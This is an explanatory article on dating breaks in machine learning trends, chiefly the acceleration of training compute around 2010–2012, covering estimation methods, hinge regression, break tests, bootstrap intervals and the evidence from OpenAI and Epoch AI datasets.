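# Breaks in machine learning trends: how they are dated and how long they took to be recognized

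## What is a break in a trend, and when does it count as recognized?

A break in a trend is a lasting change in the pace or level of something that had grown steadily until then. For example, the computation used to train notable machine learning models doubled roughly every 20 months from the 1950s until about 2010, and roughly every six months after that, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). The first published description of two separate eras came in November 2019, in an addendum to OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. By then the faster growth had been under way for at least seven years.

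Over ten years, doubling every 20 months multiplies a quantity by 64, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about a million. Why such a large change could go undescribed for so long depends partly on how we measure it and partly on what we mean by recognizing it.

### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, over many passes through example data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

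Papers often leave this figure out, so researchers estimate it. OpenAI's analysts used two methods, and applied both to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's developers had reported training it for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do this kind of arithmetic quickly. The analysts first multiplied the chips' speed, 1.58 trillion operations per second each, by 5.5 days, assumed that a third of this capacity did useful work, and got about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. They also counted the operations directly, using the size of the network, the 1.2 million training images and the 90 passes through them, and got about 4.7 × 10^17. The two methods do not always agree this closely. The analysts aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and only within a factor of ten for models from before 2012.

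The count normally covers only the final training run. Developers train many trial versions first but rarely report how much compute those used. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives this reason for leaving them out in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), its summary of the Sevilla paper. The omission matters when a developer shifts its effort from one stage to another. A chart of training compute drops between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5, but Epoch AI concluded that developing GPT-5 as a whole, including experiments, probably took more compute.

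The trend also depends on which models are included. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems, each of which had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the best previous results, or notable use in practice. They used their own judgment for models from 2020 onward, which were too recent for citation counts to mean much.

### Logarithmic scales and units

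Compute for the systems in that collection ranges from tens of thousands of operations in the 1950s to nearly 10^24 around 2020. On a linear scale, the last few models would fill the whole height of the chart and every earlier one would lie flat along the bottom. Researchers therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase, or order of magnitude (OOM), takes up the same height. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line, and a change of pace appears as a bend. An error of a factor of two takes up about 0.3 OOM anywhere on the chart.

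The steepness of the line is the growth rate. If compute starts at C₀ and rises by s orders of magnitude a year, then after t years it stands at

C(t) = C₀ × 10^(s × t)

A line with slope s, in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, has a yearly growth factor of 10^s. Doubling is a rise of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301 OOM, so it takes about 0.301/s years, or 3.61/s months.

Take the doubling time of 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022. A year holds 12/5.7 = 2.105 such periods. Multiplying by 0.301 gives a slope of about 0.63 OOM a year, and 10^0.63 is about 4.3, so compute grew about 4.3 times a year. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

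| Doubling time | Slope (OOM a year) | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 0.18 | 1.5 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 0.30 | 2 times | about 1,000 times |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 4 times | about 1 million times |
| 5.7 months | 0.63 | 4.3 times | about 2.2 million times |
| 5.2 months | 0.69 | 5 times | about 9 million times |

Published sources give growth rates as a multiple per year, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading language models since 2020 at 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOM a year, which are all the same rate.

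Rounding can make one growth rate look like several. For the years up to 2010, Sevilla and colleagues' results table gives a slope of 0.2 OOM a year and a doubling time of 21.3 months, but a slope of exactly 0.2 would mean a doubling time of 18 months. Their abstract gives 20 months for this era and their conclusion gives 18. These differences don't reflect a change in the growth rate, and all the doubling times fall inside the paper's 95% interval of 17 to 29 months.

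### Kinks, jumps and things that resemble them

On a logarithmic chart a break can take the form of a kink, a jump or both together. At a kink the line bends, because the growth rate changes while the level carries on from where it was. At a jump the whole line shifts up or down. A regression in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, covers both. With time counted from the date of the break, c, it becomes

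log₁₀ C = a + b(t − c) + J × [t > c] + K × (t − c) × [t > c] + noise

The bracket [t > c] equals 1 after the break and 0 before it. J is the size of the jump in OOM, and K is the change in slope in OOM per year. The break is a pure kink if J is zero and a pure jump if K is zero.

A jump can be seen much sooner than a kink. After a jump with J = 1, every new model is ten times above the old trend from the first day. After a kink with K = 0.4, close to the change in the opening case, the gap starts at zero and reaches 2.5 times after one year, ten times after two and a half years and a hundred times after five. Individual models also scatter widely around any trend line. In 2014 alone, the notable models that Epoch AI lists range from below 10^14 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude, so a gap of 2.5 times does not stand out.

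How often observations arrive also limits which kinds of break one can tell apart. In the econometrics paper *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models*, Kaddoura (2026) points out that a jump between two consecutive observations looks exactly like a steep, continuous climb between them. One can describe the same data as a single jump or as two kinks in quick succession. This is a practical difficulty for compute trends, since Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 models from 1952 to 2010, or about one every three years.

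An outlier is a single point far from the line, with its neighbours still on it. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) observed in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* that standard methods for finding breaks often add extra ones to accommodate outliers. Two examples in the compute data are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind programs that play the board game Go and used most of their training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI left both out of its main 2024 estimate for the largest models because they were enough to distort the trend. Sevilla and colleagues dropped five systems with unusually low compute, each more than two standard deviations below other models of its time, but kept the unusually large ones because those were the models they wanted to study. They picked out the low outliers by eye and then set the threshold to match, which is reasonable, but someone else could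 choose differently. When an unusually large model first appears, it could be an outlier or the first sign of a jump, and researchers can tell which only from later models.

Smooth acceleration is a harder case because it has no date. The growth rate rises a little every year, so the line on a logarithmic chart curves upward without a corner. Kaddoura, comparing statistical models, notes that a model that lets a relationship vary freely over time can trace the curve but doesn't identify an event that could be dated. A model fitted with one kink will return a date even when the true trend is a smooth curve. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI noted that the difference in growth before and after 2010 might reflect a smooth acceleration over the longer history, and left the question open.

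### Four events that all pass for recognition

Economists use the term "recognition lag" for the time a government or central bank takes to notice a shock. For a break in a machine learning trend, at least four events could count as recognition, and they can be years apart.

Researchers may change what they do by buying more GPUs, training larger networks or dropping methods that used to work best. Speech recognition researchers switched to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) between 2009 and early 2012, according to Sevilla and colleagues. The lag between a break and a change in practice can be zero or negative, because the new behaviour often causes the break. Researchers can also change their practice without being aware of the trend. A laboratory knows that its own training runs have grown, but it has no particular reason to work out the growth rate of the whole field.

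Someone may publish an explicit claim that the trend has changed, which requires figures for both sides of the break. OpenAI's original 2018 analysis only hinted at a break. It charted fast growth from 2012 onward and noted that using GPUs for machine learning had been uncommon before then. The 2019 addendum made the claim explicit by supplying data back to 1959, giving a doubling time of about two years for the earlier era and 3.4 months for the later one, and describing "two distinct eras". Unless qualified, "recognition lag" means the time from the break to the first explicit public claim.

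Someone may date the change statistically, with a measure of how far off the date might be. A claim that only gives a year, such as OpenAI's "~2012", doesn't do this. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) covers methods that test a finished set of data for breaks and put confidence intervals around their dates. This kind of dating has to wait for data to accumulate. As a matter of policy, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that dates American recessions waits until it has no doubt that a turning point occurred and until the statistical agencies have had time to revise their figures. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the month of each turning point beside the date of the announcement, and the gaps run from four months to 21. For example, the committee announced on December 1, 2008 that a recession had begun after a peak in December 2007.

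Finally, the new rate may become the standard baseline, the figure that forecasters reach for when they have no special reason to choose another. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis proposed such a baseline when it recommended growth of 4 to 5 times a year as the starting point for expectations. Whether others adopt a proposal is a separate matter, and adoption tends to be gradual. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, followed American forecasts of long-run growth in output per hour through the 1990s. Economists now place the acceleration in the middle of that decade. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, put long-run growth at 1.3% a year in early 1995, 1.2% in 1997, 1.8% in 1999 and 2.7% in 2001. Forecasts like these, the three economists found, closely follow a simple rule:

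new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

Their benchmark value for λ is 0.115 with yearly data. At that value, a forecaster needs between five and six years to close half the gap between the forecast and the new trend after a lasting change. The rule is cautious because yearly productivity figures fluctuate about as much as the trend itself moved. Since the adjustment is gradual, the lag to a new baseline has no single end point, and anyone who reports a lag has to say how much of the adjustment they require.

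Each of these lags also depends on the date chosen for the break. Fels (1968), in *Dates of Peaks and Troughs*, reviewed how quickly forecasters noticed past recessions and remarked that their performance in 1929 looks much better against the NBER's revised date for the peak, August, than against the original one, June. The effect is larger for training compute. OpenAI's November 2019 claim came seven years after the break if it occurred in 2012, and more than nine years after if it occurred in 2010.

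### Research judgment

Research judgment is the ability of a person or a model to predict which research directions or experiments will succeed. People learn it from experience in a particular period. Judgment drift is a fall in the accuracy of that judgment because what succeeds has changed since the person or model learned it. A break in compute growth could cause this. A researcher in 2010 who expected the old pace to hold would have planned for training runs about eight times larger by 2015, whereas doubling every six months gives about a thousand times, enough to make many experiments practical that had looked hopeless. Judgment drift seldom leaves a public record, but a break in compute leaves dated models and papers, so the delays in recognizing breaks may give a rough idea of how long outdated expectations can last. The comparison is loose because some researchers adapt without ever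 seeing the chart, as those in speech recognition did, and judgment can also go out of date while compute grows at the same pace as before.

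## How is the date of a break estimated?

The standard method is to draw a line with one bend, try the bend at every plausible date, and keep the date that fits the data best. Epoch AI used this method to look for a change of pace in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

### The hinge regression

1. Take the logarithm of any quantity that grows by a constant factor, such as training compute. ECI scores need no logarithm.
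2. List the candidate dates. Epoch AI tried 5,000, all between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates in its data.
3. For each candidate date τ, fit the line y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) by least squares. The last term is zero until τ and then counts the years since τ, so the line bends at τ like a hinge without jumping. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it.
4. Add up the squared vertical distances between the data and the fitted line. This total is the residual sum of squares, or RSS. Keep the τ that gives the smallest.
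5. Check that the bend earns its place by comparing the result with a single straight line.
6. Repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to see how much the date varies.

Once the break date τ is fixed, step 3 is an ordinary regression with an exact solution, so only the date has to be searched for. Both halves of the line have to be fitted together. Epoch AI at first fitted the second half separately and then shifted it to meet the first. Correcting this, after a reader's suggestion, moved the best date by one day.

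A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero. Step 5 therefore needs a penalty for the extra freedom, and the usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of quantities estimated, which is two for a straight line (a and b) and four for the hinge (a, b, c and τ). A lower BIC is better, so the hinge is preferred only if it cuts the RSS by a factor of more than n^(2/n). That factor is 1.58 for ten points and 1.40 for 17.

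### A ten-point example

Suppose one model appears each year, and the base-10 logarithm of its compute rises by 0.2 a year until year 5 and by 0.6 a year afterwards. Each observation either lies on this trend or is off by 0.2, a factor of about 1.6 in compute.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trend | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
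| Error | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Observed | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Least squares gives these results for three candidate dates and for a line with no bend:

| Bend at | Fitted line | RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 1.047 + 0.153t + 0.376 × max(0, t − 4) | 0.414 |
| Year 5 | 1 + 0.2t + 0.4 × max(0, t − 5) | 0.320 |
| Year 6 | 0.882 + 0.265t + 0.375 × max(0, t − 6) | 0.582 |
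| None | 0.636 + 0.370t | 1.144 |

I chose the errors so that fitting a hinge at year 5 recovers the true line exactly. Eight points miss that line by 0.2 each, so the squared errors sum to 8 × 0.04 = 0.32. The BIC is lower for the hinge (−25.2) than for the straight line (−17.1), so the data clearly favour a bend.

The data are less clear about the date of the break. A bend at year 4.5 gives an RSS of 0.344, only 0.024 above the minimum, while a single point that misses the fitted line by 0.2 adds 0.04. The estimated date is also sensitive to individual points. If the analyst overestimates the year-5 model's compute by a factor of two, its value rises from 1.8 to 2.1 and the best date moves to about 4.5. An overestimate by a factor of four moves the date to 4.0. Errors in the slopes stay modest in these cases. This is typical, as data that determine the two growth rates fairly well can still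 leave the date of the break uncertain.

### Why the ordinary test fails

Before BIC became common, the natural tool was the test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It compares the two fits through the ratio

F(τ) = [(RSS of the straight line − RSS with a break at τ) / q] ÷ [RSS with a break at τ / (n − m)]

where q is the number of coefficients that may change at the break and m is the number in the larger model. In the example q is 1 and m is 3, so F at year 5 is 0.824 ÷ (0.320/7), or about 18. The ordinary 5% cutoff is 5.6.

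That cutoff is valid only for a date chosen in advance. In a series with no break, F exceeds 5.6 at any one date about one time in twenty, so an analyst who calculates F at every date and reports the largest has many chances to exceed it. The theory also requires a true date, and there is none if nothing changed, because c is then zero and τ has no effect on the line.

Richard Quandt, also in 1960, proposed using the largest value over all candidate dates as the test statistic. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out in general how large that maximum becomes by chance, and his cutoffs are much higher than those for a date known beforehand. *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, gives an example in which three coefficients may change and the break may fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the sample. The 5% cutoff is then 4.71, compared with about 2.6 for a known date.

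Even the higher cutoffs can be too lenient in small samples. In his 2012 lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, the econometrician Bruce Hansen tested whether an equation for forecasting American economic growth had a break. The largest statistic was 27, just over Andrews's 1% cutoff of 26.72. When he ran the test on simulated data without a break, the largest statistic was at least that high 10.6% of the time.

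Andrews's cutoffs also assume that the explanatory variables fluctuate around a stable level, which calendar time does not do. Simulation is safer for a hinge, and *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) gives a procedure. It fits a straight line to the data, then multiplies each residual (the distance between a data point and the line) by a random draw from a normal distribution. This produces an artificial series that is about as noisy as the real one but has no bend. The procedure then searches that series for its best bend, exactly as before, and records how much the bend improves the fit. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial series in which the improvement was at least as large as in the real data.

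Hansen applied this method to the claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes some threshold. In 218 years of American data, the best bend was at debt of 43.8% of GDP, but 15% of the artificial series produced an equally good one. The data therefore could not rule out a straight line, even though the search returned a precise-looking threshold.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Three breaks can be placed in 100 observations in more than 150,000 ways, but there are at most 5,050 different segments between breaks, so their algorithm fits each segment once and then finds the best combination. They also provided a test of no breaks against any number up to a chosen maximum, and a sequence of tests, each of which checks for one more break than has already been found. According to the survey *Structural Breaks in Time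 Series*, this sequence estimated the number of breaks better in simulations than information criteria such as BIC, although it can stop too early. The survey recommends first testing whether there is any break.

When a series has several breaks, analysts often find the strongest, split the data there, and search each part again. This works for changes in an average level, but the same survey reports a 2017 proof that it fails for breaks in a linear trend. The method is therefore unsafe for compute data, and someone who suspects changes in both 2010 and 2018 should search for the two dates jointly.

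### An interval for the date

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a break's date by resampling the data. From a dataset of 100 models, an analyst draws 100 at random with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. Refitting the hinge to this sample gives a new date. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 90% of the dates form a 90% interval. For the ECI, Epoch AI's best estimate was April 2024, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

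The ten-point example shows where such widths come from. About a third of resamples lack the year-5 point, and removing only that point moves the best date from 5.0 to 4.0.

Econometricians also have formulas for the interval, but these can give very different results. Hansen's slides date a break in the growth equation to the last quarter of 1980. Bai's method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller designed another method because Bai's intervals are too narrow for small breaks. Their interval runs from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimated date. For the variance of growth, which fell sharply in the early 1980s, Bai's interval is two quarters long. Hansen recommends plotting the squared error against the candidate date. The plot for the variance has a sharp V at the best date, while the plot for the growth equation has no well-defined minimum, which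 is consistent with a weak break or none.

### Choices that matter for AI data

Economists mostly work with quarterly figures collected the same way each time. Datasets of AI models have irregular dates and uncertain values, and it is debatable which models belong in them. Several of the analyst's choices can change the estimated date of a break.

Researchers interested in the frontier often discard every model that did not beat all earlier ones. Epoch AI's ECI analysis started from 149 models and fitted its hinge to 17. Sevilla and colleagues found 26 record-setters in seven decades of compute data, ten of them from before 2010. These points are few, and they depend on one another because a model counts only if it beats the previous record. Suppose one model lands half an order of magnitude above a trend rising by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Models exactly on trend then set no records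 for the next ten months. The resulting leap and gap can make a hinge fit falsely show fast growth that later slowed. Sevilla and colleagues warn against regressions on record-setters because outliers tend to dominate them.

Epoch AI has used two partial remedies. For its ECI interval, it resampled the full dataset and picked out the records again each time, so the interval reflects some of the dependence. For compute, its 2024 analysis used models that were among the ten largest at release, a rule less sensitive to a single very large model. Epoch AI found similar growth rates when it replaced ten with any number from five to 20.

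A bend placed just before the last data point can fit that point perfectly, whatever its value, so analysts exclude break dates near the ends of the data. Hansen's slides recommend leaving out 15% of the sample at each end, and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis required at least ten models on each side of the break. Ten can be too few when models scatter widely. For the full set of notable models, the 90% interval for growth after the break ran from four times a year to more than 100,000 times a year, because some resamples placed the break in late 2023 and estimated the new slope from a few months of data. A longer minimum segment prevents such results but delays the reporting of real breaks.

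**A kink or a jump.** Allowing the line to jump at τ as well as bend adds a fifth quantity to estimate, and makes the estimate of τ less precise if the true trend only bends. If the true trend jumps, the error in the estimated position halves when the sample doubles. If it has a kink and the analyst fits a kink, halving the error takes about four times the data. If it has a kink but the analyst's model permits a jump, halving the error takes about eight times the data. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019) showed that the estimate in this last case improves only with the cube root of the sample size. With the few dozen points of a typical frontier dataset, the choice between a kink and a jump can affect the estimated date as much as the data do.

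When Sevilla and colleagues dropped low outliers, they compared each model with others published within a year and a half of it. Just after a jump, the models still on the old trend are the low ones, so dropping them makes the change look more abrupt. Dropping high outliers could remove the first evidence of the jump. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, a jump had the better BIC when the two AlphaGo outliers were included, and a kink had the better BIC when they were excluded. When the result depends on two models, it is sensible to report it both with and without them.

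Models can take years to meet a criterion for notability such as 1,000 citations, so the list of notable models from any given year keeps changing long afterwards. Epoch AI had compute estimates for 98 notable models from 2010 onward in its 2022 paper and for 333 two years later. A break date estimated today therefore rests on data points that an observer at the time did not have. Adding models later can also change the slope of the trend line. Sevilla and colleagues expected that widening their search would turn up many low-compute, little-cited recent models but few from decades ago, since old papers are harder to find. This would lower the recent end of the early trend and make its growth look slower.

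Epoch AI wanted its analysis of ECI capability scores to include data from before 2023, when few models had scores on many of the benchmarks. It therefore accepted models with three scores instead of the usual four. It warned that the estimates from that period, which determine the slope before the break, were very uncertain.

**Error in the compute estimates.** When Sevilla and colleagues resampled their data, they also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, a range that matches the typical gap between two ways of estimating the same model's compute. Notable models from the same year can differ in compute by a factor of a million, so random errors of this size change little in a large dataset. They matter more in a short list of records, as the half-year shift in the ten-point example suggests.

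Compute estimates for recent models can be off by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's data give GPT-4 a 90% interval from 8 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a fivefold range, and GPT-5 a tenfold range. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, was inferred from benchmark scores. This assumes that compute and scores still have their earlier relationship, which is risky in a study of whether something changed. Errors shared by many models are worse than random ones because resampling does not reveal them. If developers stop publishing their compute in a certain year and estimates after that are consistently too low, the data will contain a jump that did not occur in the compute actually used.

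### Does a kinked line predict better than a curve?

BIC scores models partly on how closely they fit data the analyst already has, and a kinked line can score better than a straight one even when the true trend is a smooth curve. Epoch AI acknowledged that its ECI analysis had not tested smooth exponential growth as an alternative. Its 2024 compute analysis included one smooth alternative and used tenfold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the data from the rest. However, most of the held-out points have neighbours on both sides, which makes them easier to predict than future points.

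Expanding-window validation directly tests how well each candidate curve forecasts. The analyst fits the curve to the early data only, predicts the later points and measures the error, usually as the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared prediction error). The analyst then adds one observation to the early data and repeats the process.

The same check on the ten-point series compares a straight line, a hinge whose date is re-estimated each time, and a parabola, which on a logarithmic scale means a steadily rising growth rate.

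| Data used | Points predicted | Straight line | Hinge | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–7 | 8 and 9 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Years 0–8 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The parabola predicts best on average, although a kinked line generated the data. With data up to year 7, the hinge has the right break date but only two points after the bend for estimating the new slope. By chance, both lie above the trend, so the estimate is 0.77 a year instead of 0.6. One more year of data corrects it. (The perfect score in the last row is luck, because the year-9 point lies exactly on the trend.) So if a smooth curve forecasts better soon after a suspected break, that is weak evidence that the change was smooth.

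Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the forecasts of eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves included a straight line, a line with at most one break, a parabola, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysts measured errors up to a year ahead but chose six months as the main horizon before seeing the results, so that they could not pick the horizon that suited a favoured curve. They also prepared each dataset in four ways: keeping only the record-setting models, keeping only the main numbered releases of three large developers, carrying the best score so far forward to every day, and drawing a straight line between one record and the next. The last method guards against mistaking the extra data points from more frequent model releases for faster progress.

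Finally, they removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily series, and checked whether a different curve ranked first. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. It does show when there is too little data to distinguish a kink from a curve. On three of the four measures, several accelerating curves predicted well enough that the analysts could not settle on a precise growth rate.

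## Did training compute speed up in 2010 or in 2012?

OpenAI, whose first dataset happened to begin in 2012, dated the change to about that year. Sevilla and colleagues dated it to about 2010, based on the history of deep learning. Neither group chose its date by searching for the best-fitting break. The compute figures somewhat favor 2010, but they are too few and too scattered to be conclusive.

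### OpenAI's fifteen systems

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, contains the AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero chart. The analysis covers 15 systems, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, in December 2017. Each system had to be fairly well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail for an estimate. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of compute gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of about 11 times a year. AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. If compute had only kept up with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the increase would have been sevenfold.

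OpenAI's headline figures were slightly different at first. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's post, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law. The line of best fit gave 3.43 months, so the later change to 3.4 was rounding.

Amodei and Hernandez measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. Their direct count for AlexNet starts from 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, each of which is two operations. Training takes about three times as many operations as running the network, because it also includes a backward pass through the layers to adjust the parameters. The direct count gives about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days for the whole training run, and their estimate from GPU time gives 0.0058.

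Amodei and Hernandez did the same double calculation for several other systems:

| System | Counting operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 22 | 31 |

The two methods never differ by more than about 40%, and the systems span more than three orders of magnitude, so errors of this size barely affect the slope.

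Because the data began in 2012, they could not show a break in that year.

### Adding the older systems

Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the chart backwards in the November 2019 addendum by adding eleven systems, starting with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. The eleven also included NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text; the backgammon program TD-Gammon; and LeNet-5, which read handwritten characters. The training compute of these older systems doubled every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. The booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the chart, but the analysts counted only systems that learn, which excluded the expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) that attracted much of the investment.

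OpenAI attributed the trend to limits on how much compute those projects could use and to how much people were willing to spend on larger experiments. It also warned that the data alone did not support a strong conclusion.

OpenAI divided its two eras at the same point where its two datasets meet. The systems it added to its analysis all came before AlexNet, and its original dataset began with AlexNet. OpenAI did not report trying any other date. Its slow era includes a network that broke the record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This appears to be a network that Dan Cireşan and colleagues published in 2010, which Sevilla and colleagues cite as evidence that the fast era had already begun.

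### Moving the split by two years

Sevilla and colleagues had 123 milestone systems, about five times as many as OpenAI, and could compare the two dates directly. They fitted separate lines to the models before and after each one. The brackets hold 95% intervals:

| Split at the start of | Models before | Doubling time before | Models after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3) | 98 | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) |
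| 2012 | 26 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) | 91 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) |

The growth rates are nearly the same with either date, because only seven models change eras. The finding of two very different growth rates is therefore fairly secure, but we cannot use the rates to decide which date is right. Sevilla and colleagues say it is unclear when the fast era started and that they saw no noticeable jump between the two eras.

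The levels of the fitted lines are more informative than their slopes. With the split at 2010, the earlier line ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the later one starts at about 10^15, five times higher. With the split at 2012, the earlier line ends at about 3 × 10^15 and the later one starts at about 10^17, more than thirty times higher. A break in 2012 therefore requires a large jump as well as a change of slope, so 2010 fits better if compute sped up without jumping.

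If the trend changed slope without a jump, the change would fall where the two fitted lines cross, which is earlier than both 2010 and 2012. With the 2010 split, the later line starts about 0.7 orders of magnitude above the earlier one and pulls away by about 0.47 a year, so the lines cross about a year and a half before the split, in about 2008. The 2012 split has a larger gap, but its lines also cross in about 2008. This calculation is rough and could be off by a year or more, because the published end points are rounded and the two lines were fitted separately, without being required to meet.

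Including the seven models from 2010 and 2011 in the earlier trend raises its fitted value at the start of 2012 from about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to 3 × 10^15 FLOP. As a group, these models used considerably more compute than the trend fitted without them predicts.

### The historical argument for 2010

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 for reasons largely unrelated to these fits. Most accounts start the deep learning era with AlexNet, which was large, ran on GPUs and clearly beat traditional methods in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. But the paper points to earlier systems with some or all of these features.

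Models at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s. By early 2012, Cireşan and colleagues had trained networks with up to nine hidden layers (those between input and output), compared with eight in AlexNet by its paper's count.

Researchers had also trained models on GPUs well before AlexNet. A 2005 paper explained why GPUs would be useful for machine learning, and in 2006 another group used them to train convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. Researchers trained support-vector machines, a different kind of model, on GPUs in 2008 and a network with 100 million parameters in 2009.

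Cireşan's networks substantially improved the best results on MNIST in 2010 and 2011, and another won a traffic-sign recognition contest before AlexNet appeared. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat every competitor on a Wall Street Journal language task in 2010 with a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time.

The paper's last evidence comes from speech recognition. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton ran a workshop whose description suggested that the field would need deep networks to overcome its main difficulties. By 2012 four leading speech laboratories had jointly published their view that deep learning would bring major advances.

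Sevilla and colleagues concluded that 2010 was the date "most consistent with the evidence". By then, they argued, GPU training of large models was already common, a few deep networks were highly competitive, and speech researchers were starting to switch.

The argument shows that AlexNet was less of a beginning than its reputation suggests, but it is weaker as a way of choosing a year. Model size alone would put the start in the early 2000s, and GPU training would put it in 2005 or 2006. Speech recognition changed between 2009 and 2012, a period that includes both candidate years and so favors neither. Only the strong results support 2010 specifically, and the paper lists just a handful of those.

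The argument also dates only the arrival of a method, which can exist for years before enough people use it to change how compute grows across the field. Growth in compute could have sped up before deep learning was widespread for another reason, such as cheaper hardware. In their summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues more cautiously place the start of the era between 2010 and 2012.

### The case for 2012

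The strongest argument for 2012 is that a trend changes only when many groups change what they do. A few laboratories were training deep networks on GPUs before AlexNet, and its very public victory is the usual explanation for why so many others followed. On this view, Cireşan's and Mikolov's networks were forerunners, and it makes sense to date the change to when their approach became normal.

The two groups disagree about when GPU training became common. OpenAI wrote that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012, and that most of the results it charted from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that GPU training of large models was already common by 2010. Neither group counted how many papers used GPUs each year. The examples from 2005 to 2011 show that several groups trained models on GPUs, but not that the practice was common. A count of GPU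 use in conference papers from 2008 to 2013 could settle the question.

### Compute from 2010 to 2012

Epoch AI publishes a list of notable models with their estimated compute, and 18 of them date from the three years in dispute. The table shows the spread for each year, in FLOP:

| Year | Models | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^16 |
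| 2011 | 5 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| 2012 | 8 | 4.3 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 6.0 × 10^17 |

The median training compute of notable models rose about twentyfold from 2010 to 2011 and about elevenfold from 2011 to 2012. At the old pace it would have risen about 1.5-fold each year. It was therefore already growing fast before AlexNet came out, which favours 2010 over 2012.

The samples are very small, though. Four of the five models from 2011 came from one Swiss laboratory, IDSIA, where Cireşan worked. The jump in the median that year may reflect that group's good GPU code more than a change across the field.

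The highest value in each year follows a different path. Mikolov's language model from September 2010 used 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, and nothing in the list passed it until June 2012. In July 2012, a Google system that learned to recognize objects from unlabelled images reached 6.0 × 10^17. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17 two months later, so it was not the largest training run of its year.

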